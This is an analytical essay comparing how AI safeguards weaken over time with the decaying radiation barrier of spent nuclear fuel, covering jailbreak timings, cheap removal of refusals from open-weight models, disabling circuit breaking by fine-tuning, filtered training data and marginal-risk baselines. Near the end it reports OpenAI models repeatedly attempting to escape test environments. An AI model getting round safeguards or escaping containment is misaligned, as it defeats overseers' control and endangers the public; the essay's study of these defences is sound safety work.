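| Filtering of training data | Keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model | Yes | Only by training a new model |
| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline harmful requests | Yes, but users can remove it | Only in hosted models |
| Tamper-resistant training | Makes harmful retraining harder | Yes, with limited success so far | Only in hosted models |
| Input and output filters | Block harmful requests and answers | No | Yes |
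| Account checks | Limit sensitive uses to trusted people | No | Yes |
| Security of the weights | Prevents theft of the model | No, because publication makes theft unnecessary | Yes, until someone steals a copy |

A hosted model can combine safeguards in its weights with safeguards outside them. OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model to refuse a wider range of requests from users its systems have flagged as high-risk. This behavior is trained into the weights, but it depends on a monitoring system that would not come with a published copy of the model.

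Securing a model's weights is especially important because theft would remove every other outer layer at once. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened weight security and other controls after a security incident in 2026 and early signs that Astra might have dangerous cyber abilities.

Safeguards trained into a model are copied along with its weights, but they can still be weak. Refusal training usually changes how a model responds without removing what it knows, so further training can bring that knowledge back into use. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that basic techniques can cheaply remove refusals from open-weight models. The developer cannot recall copies that other people hold or fix weaknesses in them.

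### The spread of attack knowledge

The first person to defeat an AI safeguard may need great skill and many attempts, but anyone who reads a description of the method may need neither. Because people rarely forget a published method, a safeguard that nobody updates tends to weaken even if computing costs stay the same. The weakening is irregular, so a safeguard may hold for a year and then fail within a day of someone discovering a way around it.

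The developer of a hosted model can learn from the same discovery. OpenAI reproduces reported attacks on GPT-5.6, corrects the weakness and tests again. It also spent more than 700,000 processor-hours searching automatically for attacks that work across many kinds of request, and cheaper computing makes such searches easier for defenders as well as attackers.

OpenAI reports that Astra resists misuse significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and that the company checks new models against attacks found in previous rounds. These claims are OpenAI's own, but the process they describe could improve a hosted model's safeguards even as attack methods accumulate. Developers can't do the same for an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

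### Expert effort against hosted models

Independent evidence for such improvement comes from the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading AI models. Its testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets a model to answer a wide range of harmful requests. A jailbreak counts as a success only if the model's answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

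The Institute compared how long experts needed to get past the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. The first took 10 minutes, because the tester could use a weakness that was already public. The second required a new method and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long by the Institute's figure.

This is good evidence that a barrier can get stronger, but it does not establish a general trend. It compares only two systems, and some of the difference may reflect who developed them rather than when. In other tests, the AI Security Institute found that basic, widely available methods still got past the safeguards of some very recent systems, while others took specialists many hours. Biological misuse is also one of the most heavily defended areas, and the testers often found safeguards against other kinds of harm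 much easier to get past.

At the time of the report, the Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. A safeguard that takes a specialist seven hours to break may still stop most people, and the Institute expected a novice to need far longer to develop a similar attack. But once a specialist publishes a method, a novice no longer has to develop one. The safeguard's strength then depends on how quickly the developer can find and block the method.

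The AI Security Institute analysed results from a public competition in which people attacked many models. It found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance to attack, although more capable models might be expected to recognise harmful requests better. The Institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money developers put into them. A more capable model can be easier to attack if it can process a language or code that a weaker monitoring program cannot.

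Safeguards on hosted models may therefore get stronger or weaker over time, depending on whether the developer keeps working on them. The prospects are poorer for open-weight models, where the AI Security Institute saw much less progress, even in exploratory academic work.

### Filtered training data

If developers cannot add protection to an open-weight model after publication, they have to build it in beforehand, in a form that further training does not easily undo. Earlier attempts relied mainly on fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, could consistently undo the existing techniques. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a small batch of text.

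Their alternative was to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the beginning. A model trained to refuse still has the knowledge in its weights, where someone could recover it, whereas a model that never learned a subject would have to be taught it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on biology related to biological weapons, using questions that experts had designed to be harmless in themselves but to indicate more dangerous knowledge.

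The filter had two stages. A simple program first searched each pretraining document for terms from a list and passed those containing fewer than two, about 92 percent of the total. A small language model that the group had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents could then sort the rest into those to keep and those to remove. The whole process took about a day and a half on 80 processors and used less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the main model.

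The group then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). It trained one model on unfiltered data. For the strictest version, the group skipped the second stage and removed every document that the word search had picked out, which was 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents. For another version, it used the second stage to restore some harmless documents late in training.

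The result was hard to measure because a model can do well on multiple-choice questions without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 percent on the original test, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a second format in which the model could not compare the answers. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format. The researchers found no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

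O'Brien and colleagues next tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on relevant scientific text. The models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as earlier safeguards based on fine-tuning had withstood. Training on unrelated, harmless text did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly disabled "circuit breaking", a leading form of tamper-resistant training that disrupts a model's internal processing of a dangerous subject. Companies routinely fine-tune open-weight models for their own purposes, so they could accidentally remove circuit breaking.

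The finding is encouraging because the amount of further training was large by the standards of earlier tests. But the 300 million tokens used were only about 0.05 percent of the 550 billion on which the models originally trained. Each test took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour. The barrier withstood this much training, but the experiment does not show how much more would have overcome it.

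A filtered model can still use information that the user supplies or that it finds through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped against this, and combining it with filtering gave better protection than either alone, but none of the defences withstood further training combined with supplied information. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that a model probably adds little when it can search for the dangerous material, because a person could run the same search. That is a fair point about finding information, but it is less reassuring about understanding or applying it.

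The models were also small and not meant to compete with the best of their size. A more capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from the general biology it had learned, in which case filtering would protect less as models improved. Several leading developers have said they filter pretraining data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had explained precisely what they removed or how well the filtering worked. The AI Security Institute called the evidence for filtering "early" and considered it unclear how targeted and effective it could be in practice. Even so, of the trained-in safeguards tested so far, filtering seems the most likely to last.

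### Falling costs of computing and training

Cheaper computing weakens safeguards because an attacker can make more attempts against a hosted model or retrain an open-weight model for less money. A well-funded group could also train a new model without the safeguards.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives two causes of falling training costs. Better hardware provides more computing per dollar, and better algorithms need less computing for the same result. It cites Hernandez and Brown's finding that, between 2012 and 2019, better algorithms reduced the computing needed to match the performance of AlexNet, an early image-recognition model, by 97.7 percent. This is a 43-fold reduction, or about 1.7-fold a year.

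Estimates for language models are higher. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected the prices of running models on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. To isolate the contribution of algorithms, the group looked only at open-weight models, which reduced the influence of competition on prices, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. This left an improvement of about threefold a year.

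Even this figure is quite uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the estimate from that research as 3.22-fold, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.54 to 6.75. It also cites studies in which the raw price of a fixed capability fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The highest rates partly reflect cheaper hardware, changes in pricing, and developers' decisions to spend more on training so that a model costs less to run. They are therefore poor measures of algorithmic progress, but someone who only wants to rent a model benefits from a lower price whatever its cause.

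*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places models and benchmarks on a single scale to compare models that have never taken the same tests. Its estimates of how quickly algorithms have become more efficient are higher than those in earlier work but broadly consistent with them. Two different methods thus point to rapid improvement, though neither gives a very precise rate.

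Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models, the most capable available, was meanwhile rising between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning before they answered. A new capability is therefore often expensive at first, which may keep some people from using it, and then becomes cheaper quite quickly.

These studies measured the price of answering test questions or the computing needed to reach a level of general ability. None directly measured the cost of removing a safeguard. That cost also depends on the safeguard's design, the attacker's skill and, for filtered models, the availability of suitable training material. Refusals in open-weight models are already so cheap to remove that lower computing costs hardly matter. The trends are probably more relevant to the cost of training a new model and to filtered models, which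 an attacker would have to teach the missing subject.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) comes closer to a direct measurement for hosted models. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, estimated how much an attacker using its automated tools would have to spend to find a reliable way past the safeguards of four leading models. For two of them, the cost was less than $300. The group found no such method for the other two and estimated that an attacker would have to spend more than $14,000. These figures compare safeguards at one time, so they do not show whether or how fast the cost is falling. They also do not apply to retraining an open-weight model.

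### A worked example

Since nobody has measured the rate at which the cost of defeating a safeguard falls, an example has to use invented figures. Suppose that it costs $1 million to defeat a certain safeguard today, and that the cost falls by the same factor *r* every year. After *t* years,

cost = $1,000,000 / *r*^*t*

This is an exponential decline, like that of a single radioactive isotope. The cost reaches $10,000 when it has fallen a hundredfold, so

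*t* = log(100) / log(*r*).

This takes about 4.2 years if the cost falls threefold a year, and two years if it falls tenfold. The next table applies the same formula to several of the published rates. These rates describe the efficiency and price of AI models in general, so applying them to a safeguard is an assumption.

| Yearly fall in cost | What the rate describes | Time from $1 million to $10,000 |
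|---|---|---|
| 1.54-fold | Algorithms, low end of the confidence interval | 10.7 years |
| 3-fold | Algorithms, main estimate | 4.2 years |
| 5-fold | Total price, low estimate | 2.9 years |
| 6.75-fold | Algorithms, high end of the confidence interval | 2.4 years |
| 10-fold | Total price, high estimate | 2.0 years |

Uncertainty about algorithms alone changes the answer from less than three years to more than ten. Starting with a stronger safeguard has a smaller effect. Doubling the initial cost to $2 million adds between seven and eight months if the cost falls threefold a year, and less than four months if it falls tenfold. Raising the initial cost fortyfold, about as much as expert time rose between the Institute's two tests, would add 3.4 years at the slower rate and 1.6 years at the faster.

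A constant rate is also unlikely. Some of the cost may be for expert labour, which does not get cheaper along with computing. If computing accounts for $900,000 of the million and experts for $100,000, and computing costs fall threefold each year, the total is about $109,000 after 4.2 years and never drops below $100,000. But a published method or a capable AI assistant could reduce the need for experts, and the cost might then fall much faster than the formula predicts. The formula shows how sensitive the result is to the rate, but it would be a poor basis for predicting when a particular safeguard will fail.

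### Comparable open models

A safeguard can also lose its value while remaining intact, if another model with similar abilities and weaker safeguards becomes available. When a hosted model refuses someone's harmful request, that person can use the other model instead. The hosted model's safeguard then has little effect on its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what other models and tools already make possible.

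How soon this happens depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind the best hosted ones. Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the gap had averaged four months since January. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The average gap on the index was 8 points. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and about 7 points.

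Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, illustrates such a gap. It came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6 on the index, between two hosted models from the previous November, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (149.7) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). That put it about five months behind. The scores are uncertain, however. Epoch AI gives a range of 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6, which includes its main estimate of 158 for GPT-5.5, a hosted model released in the same month. Some of this uncertainty probably affects all the models alike, but the lag for any one pair is much less certain than the average lag.

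The lag also varies by subject. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading hosted models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Epoch's general estimates rose slightly while the Institute's gap on cyber tasks narrowed, so inferring a trend from either alone would be unwise. The Institute's measure seems more relevant for judging a safeguard against cyber misuse.

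A safeguard may stop being useful earlier or later than these lags suggest. An open-weight model may match a hosted one on average but be weaker on the dangerous subject, especially if its developer filtered the training data. It may also need more computing power than most people can afford. But an attacker doesn't need to wait for an open-weight model if another hosted model has the same abilities and poor safeguards. FAR.AI's results suggest that such alternatives can exist among leading models at the same time.

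The AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems are still worthwhile because they delay widespread misuse. It calls the time between when defenders learn of or anticipate a capability and when malicious users can exploit it in practice the "adaptation buffer". During that time, governments can strengthen regulation, and others can put the capability to beneficial use and prepare for attacks. This seems right, but if open-weight models without effective protection follow four months later, even a perfect safeguard on the leading hosted model would extend the buffer by only about four months. In the worked example, the hosted safeguard could still cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to defeat by the time people no longer had any reason to attack it.

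Filtering the training data of open-weight models could lengthen the delay, if it works on larger models. But every developer of a comparable model would have to do it, since one unfiltered model would make the knowledge available.

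## How far the comparison between spent fuel and AI holds

There seems to be no published comparison of AI safeguards with self-protecting fuel, although the search was limited. The comparison therefore has to rest on the structure of the two problems, and it helps only where they have similar parts that behave in similar ways.

Broader comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are common. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the IAEA's inspection regime is the most frequently cited model for international AI governance. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares AI training with uranium enrichment and finds the analogy imperfect but encouraging. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that AI is a general-purpose technology and that the analogy inflates hopes of controlling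 its spread. This is a fair warning against copying nuclear controls, but it applies less to a comparison of how barriers and thresholds age, which doesn't assume that governments can control AI.

The closest existing comparison is a thought experiment in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* by Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member. She imagines a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a weapon keeps falling, until even the traces in a large plot of soil would matter. Controls would have to cover more and more people and would become less effective. She thinks this describes AI but not nuclear weapons. Spent fuel is a partial exception, because the plutonium in a given assembly becomes easier to extract, though over a century or more.

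### Marginal risk as a relative benchmark

The spent fuel standard judges surplus plutonium by what it adds to the danger from civilian spent fuel. Marginal risk applies the same subtraction to AI:

marginal risk = total risk with the new model − total risk without it

The answer depends on what "without it" includes. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list several baselines that AI companies could use, such as human performance, the models available in a past year, the company's own previous model or a competitor's model. They consider the last of these unusual. An airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The spent fuel standard is a rare precedent for this kind of baseline, since it measures two governments' weapons plutonium against the condition of plutonium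 that mostly belongs to other owners.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that the difference should be an absolute amount, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Likewise, for plutonium, adding 6 to 8 percent to the risk from civilian spent fuel is acceptable only if that risk is fairly small.

The two cases differ in how risk grows with quantity. Only one thief can use a stolen kilogram of plutonium, so the risk plausibly rises with the number of kilograms. Any number of people can use the same published model at once, so a second open-weight model with the same abilities should add very little risk. In this respect the marginal argument is stronger for AI than for plutonium. But for the same reason, the first model to reach a dangerous ability brings most of the risk.

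### OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI used marginal risk to help decide whether to publish the weights of gpt-oss, its first large open-weight model in years. Earlier developers had mostly reported how often a model, as released, refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested what a determined adversary might turn the model into in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed the adversary had strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

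The group first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. It then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. OpenAI had also roughly halved several sets of biology-related training data, but this had no clear effect, since the model did about as well on biology as another OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. These results left little reason to rely on protection inside the weights, so the decision had to depend mainly on what the model could do and what other models could already do.

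In biology, the retrained model scored one point higher than OpenAI's hosted model o3 on one internal test and lower on the others. In tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, a leading open-weight model. In cybersecurity, it scored lower than o3 on every test, and neither model could complete the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help towards a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the model would add little risk.

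The comparison with other open-weight models is more relevant than the one with o3. For biology, the group used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to represent the most that an adversary might extract from it. The National Academies panel similarly left guards out when it compared plutonium products with spent fuel, which was fair because both would be guarded in practice. But the public can reach o3 only through OpenAI's safeguards, whereas published weights have no outer protection, so an open-weight model that matched o3 would still have increased what people could easily obtain.

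Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the competing open-weight models, so they probably overstated how far gpt-oss exceeded them. They may also have underestimated gpt-oss, since better training data or tools might have drawn more out of it. This second problem gets worse with time. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which defines the company's risk thresholds, treats any single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound because the methods for using models keep improving. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also says that a comparison at release does not settle how much harm could follow, and it recommends testing again after any material change, such as a change in a model's tools. If a new test finds more risk after the weights are public, the developer can warn others but cannot undo the release.

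Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticised the assessment for using a standard that shifts over time and for having no external oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without comparable evaluations. The lack of oversight is a real weakness because the company that wanted to release the model also decided how close was close enough. The 2000 panel's judgement about plutonium was equally loose, but its members did not own the product they were judging.

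### Clauses about competitors' releases

Marginal risk can also affect how well a company protects a hosted model. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published AI safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards a model must have once it reaches certain abilities. Williams and colleagues found that at least six took some account of other developers' models. The table lists the versions they examined.

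| Company | What the framework provided |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a system with High or Critical capability and no comparable protection |
| Anthropic (May 2025) | It might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | It could adjust the security of a model whose abilities resembled those of public models with weaker security |
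| Meta (February 2025) | A model reached the critical threshold only if the harm would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | It considered what a model added to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon (February 2025) | It considered what a model added to public research and existing tools |

Under OpenAI's conditions, it would have to confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

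These clauses resemble the ceiling in the spent fuel standard, the rule that protecting material beyond the benchmark gains little while the larger stock remains as it is. But the National Academy of Sciences used its benchmark to demand more protection for material that had almost none of its own, whereas the companies' clauses allow less protection for models that already have it. If the Academy had overestimated how accessible civilian fuel was, the surplus plutonium would still have become much safer than it was as metal. A company that overestimates a competitor's model, or underestimates that model's safeguards, makes its own model less safe than before.

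Such mistakes are likely because companies keep many of their safeguards confidential, whereas anyone with the right instruments can weigh a fuel assembly and measure its dose rate. Williams and colleagues also doubt that misuse would stay constant even if the facts were clear. Malicious users might not know about the competitor's model, might find it hard to run, or might achieve more with two models than with one. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of people who use an unsafe model. This last point seems decisive for accidents, because they don't involve an adversary who would otherwise use the competitor's model.

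The frameworks have since changed. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the main justification for the change was a collective action problem, in which a developer that slows down for safety falls behind less careful ones. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists commitments related to competitors in a separate appendix. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its own framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

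A company that is allowed to relax its safeguards will not necessarily do so. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had strengthened its safeguards since July and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards.

### The falling baseline

The main objection to comparing a model with its competitors is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose, with invented figures, that developers accept any release that raises the total risk by no more than 5 percent. Ten releases could each meet this rule and together raise the risk by 63 percent (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), and twenty could raise it by 165 percent. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes how each model can appear incrementally safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns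 that nobody may notice the increase.

The same thing could have happened with plutonium. CISAC accepted a glass log with about a third of the radiation barrier of spent fuel. If the next product had needed only a third of the log's barrier, it could have had a ninth of the original, and the one after that a twenty-seventh. This did not happen because every product was judged against ordinary spent fuel rather than the weakest product accepted so far. The reference fuel's radiation does fall, but only by about 2 percent a year, and approving a weak product does not speed that up.

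Defenders of marginal risk can reply that the objection doesn't show that refusing a particular release would help. If an equally capable model is already public, withholding another one doesn't reduce the danger. This is correct, but only for models that add no danger. The 5 percent increases in the example are real, and a rule that ignores each one also ignores their sum. Competition can make things worse. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warned in 2024 that if companies took expected future models into account, each might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to. Anthropic's 2025 clause, which covered developers who were about to pass a threshold, allowed something close to this.

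OpenAI's promise to stay above the competitor's level of protection is a partial answer. If every company kept such a promise, their clauses alone could not reduce the lowest level of protection. But a single developer that had made no promise could still reduce it, and the others could then lower their own protection most of the way to that level.

A fixed baseline is a better answer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union, measures how much more a model helps with biological and chemical threats than the tools available in 2021 did. New models don't change that baseline, so the total increase stays visible. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that a fixed standard could put a careful developer at a disadvantage to competitors that take fewer precautions. It considers the choice of baseline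 unresolved.

A risk assessment can use both a fixed baseline, to measure how dangerous the whole situation has become, and a moving one, to measure what a single release would change. Wallace and colleagues recommended considering absolute as well as marginal risk largely for this reason, because a series of releases could otherwise reach a high level of capability without any clear jump. The Academy similarly set a relative standard for the surplus and separately called for better protection of all the world's plutonium.

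### Thresholds for computing and for dose

AI regulators have also adopted fixed thresholds that resemble the 100 rem per hour for self-protecting fuel. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The developer must then assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

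Dose rate and training compute are both proxies for something harder to measure. Dose rate is used to judge how long a thief could work beside the fuel, and so how hard it is to steal. Training compute is used to judge what a model can do, and so how much harm it might cause. Both are practical to use, because an inspector can measure a dose rate with an instrument and a developer can estimate compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. However, fuel above its dose-rate threshold usually needs less protection against theft, whereas a model above its compute threshold needs more.

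An assembly's dose rate falls below the threshold on a date that analysts can estimate. The amount of computing that went into a model never changes, but the same amount produces better models every year. The main estimate for language models is that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability threefold a year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^25 operations would take about 1.2 × 10^23 four years later, and models with that ability could then be far below the threshold.

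Meanwhile, cheaper hardware lets more developers exceed 10^25 operations, including many whose models are far less capable than the most advanced. Toner distinguishes policies that target the frontier, meaning the most capable models at any given time, from those that target a fixed level of capability. A fixed compute threshold will eventually cover too many models to track the frontier and too few to capture every model at a given level of capability.

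The pace is also very different. California's law on frontier models, passed in 2025, uses 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. At a threefold improvement each year, the ability that once required the higher amount would require only the lower one after

log(10) / log(3) ≈ 2.1 years.

A tenfold change in the dose threshold corresponds to about 100 years of caesium decay. A regulator that needs a decade to revise its rules could keep a dose threshold reasonably current, but its compute threshold would always be well out of date.

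The AI Act at least lets the European Commission revise its threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and a developer whose model exceeds it can argue that the model does not pose the risks in question. The threshold therefore works as a trigger for closer examination. But the power to revise a threshold has little effect if nobody uses it, as happened with the NRC's dose threshold.

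Capability tests are an alternative to compute thresholds. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds. Like the Department of Energy's task-based rule for self-protecting material, capability tests are closer to what matters but harder for outsiders to check. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* also describes capability criteria as poorly suited to risks that a model's performance alone does not reveal.

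### Retirement dates for cryptographic keys

Cryptography deals more systematically with barriers that weaken. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes dates after which federal agencies may no longer use keys of a given strength to protect new data. A strength of *n* bits means the best known attack takes about 2^*n* operations, so each additional bit doubles the work.

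| Strength | Approximate operations to break | Last year for protecting new data |
|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2013 |
| 112 bits | 5.2 × 10^33 | 2030 |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | No date based on ordinary computing |

The first figure is about an eighth of the AI Act's threshold for training compute, though the operations are of different kinds. If the cost of computing halves every two years, each extra bit adds two years of protection, and the 16 bits between the second and third strengths add 32. NIST first planned to retire 80-bit keys after 2010, then discouraged but tolerated them for three more years. Even so, organisations knew about the change long in advance.

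NIST also advises choosing an encryption strength based on how long the data must stay secret. Someone who encrypts a file in 2028 and needs to protect it for ten years should choose a strength that will still be acceptable in 2038, because an adversary may copy the encrypted file now and wait until breaking it becomes practical. People can likewise keep a copy of published model weights until better methods of defeating their protection arrive. A developer should therefore consider how long that protection has to last, which a test of how well it works on the day of release cannot show.

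Setting such dates for AI safeguards would be much harder. The strength of a cryptographic key can be calculated from its length and the known attacks, but no one can yet express the strength of refusal training or filtered data in bits. FAR.AI's cost estimates are a start, but they don't include a rate of decline. A regulator could more easily put an expiry date on the evidence, for instance by accepting a test of a hosted model's safeguards for six months and then requiring a new one. That would not predict when the safeguards will fail, but it would limit how long anyone relies on an old result.

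Cryptographers also have to plan for sudden discoveries. In 2005, researchers announced a much faster way to attack SHA-1, a widely used method for producing digital fingerprints of files. NIST ended its use for new digital signatures after 2013, and researchers first publicly demonstrated a complete attack in 2017. A sufficiently large quantum computer could similarly break most public-key encryption at any of the usual key lengths. Nobody knows when such a machine will exist, but a NIST draft of November 2024 proposed to end the use of the vulnerable methods after 2035. A retirement date can therefore be set even when the date of failure is uncertain, as long as a replacement exists and people can install it. Hosted AI models meet the second condition, but open-weight models already in circulation do not.

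### Adaptation buffers

If a barrier will eventually fail and no replacement is available, the only option left is to prepare for its failure. This is the purpose of the adaptation buffer, the delay before a foreseen ability becomes widely available. Toner thinks that trying to keep such an ability scarce forever would require increasingly intrusive controls and still fail. She would use the delay to, for example, improve the security of critical infrastructure, screen orders for synthetic DNA and develop vaccines. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that restricting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it also prevents beneficial uses. Governments should therefore also reduce the harm that a given degree of spread would cause, according to the paper.

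Toner proposes extending the buffer at both ends. Developers can delay open release, and researchers can forecast dangerous abilities earlier. Given recent gaps between hosted and open-weight models, forecasting would probably add more time. If a defence takes two years to build and comparable open-weight models follow after four months, defenders must start 20 months before the first hosted model has the ability. If the gap doubled to eight months, they would still need 16 months' warning from forecasts.

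Spent fuel offers a far longer buffer than AI does, about a century for typical power reactor fuel, yet the NRC has still not finished its new security rules for storage sites. The long buffer may contribute to the delay, since no official has to act this year. AI developers and governments have less time but also less excuse for delay, and it is hard to guess which matters more.

Toner accepts that her approach might fail if several threats arrive together, or if a new technique suddenly makes models that are already public much more capable. In the second case there would be no buffer, because the models would have spread before anyone knew what they could do.

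### Sudden failure, copies and repairs

Such surprises have no equivalent in the radiation from a spent fuel assembly, which declines smoothly. Each unstable nucleus decays suddenly, at a moment nobody can predict, but an assembly contains so many that the irregularities average out. The 289 grams of caesium-137 in the Nuclear Energy Agency's 30-year-old assembly amount to about 1.3 × 10^24 nuclei.

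An AI safeguard is more like one nucleus. Suppose that it has a 5 percent chance of failing in any month. The probability that it still works after *t* months is

0.95^*t*,

which comes to 54 percent after a year and falls to half after about 13.5 months. This looks like radioactive decay, but for a particular safeguard the half-life is only a probability. It may fail tomorrow or hold for five years. Nobody knows the monthly chance either, and failures may not be independent, because one new method might work against many models. Averaging over many safeguards would then give much less reassurance than averaging over nuclei. A regulator can schedule a review of ageing fuel decades ahead, but for AI it also needs a plan for failure without notice.

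Spent fuel and model weights also differ in how they can be guarded. Spent fuel consists of heavy objects at known sites. Inspectors can count them, and police can in principle recover a stolen one. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* attributes whatever success nuclear controls have had to a physical bottleneck, the enriched uranium that weapons require. Model weights are information, and a thief who copies them leaves the original in place. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* finds no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of weights. It notes that states have often had weapon design information but could not build a weapon because they lacked the material. A published model is itself the working tool, and a user needs only computers to run it. Some intended harms would still require equipment, materials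 and skill that no model supplies.

A mistaken AI release is much harder to correct than a mistaken disposition decision. If can-in-canister had turned out to be too easy to take apart, the government could have put the canisters in a stronger vault. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends a tiered approach, in which the degree of openness depends on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. That seems sensible because so little can be done after a release. For the same reason, the assessment should probably include a margin for later improvements in attack methods.

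Unlike spent fuel's radiation barrier, a hosted model's protection can improve over time. The caesium in an old assembly can be restored only by putting the assembly back into a reactor. OpenAI's account of November 2026 describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another can prevent or limit the harm. It also describes repeated attempts by OpenAI's own strongest models to escape their test environments.

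In nuclear terms, these are mostly engineered and institutional barriers. A hosted model is therefore closer to plutonium in a guarded vault than to spent fuel, and the panel's reasons for giving vaults no credit apply to it. The protection lasts only as long as the owner wants it and keeps paying for it. An AI company may also weaken its safeguards because a competitor has done so, whereas the caesium-137 in spent fuel decays at the same rate whatever other countries do with their plutonium.
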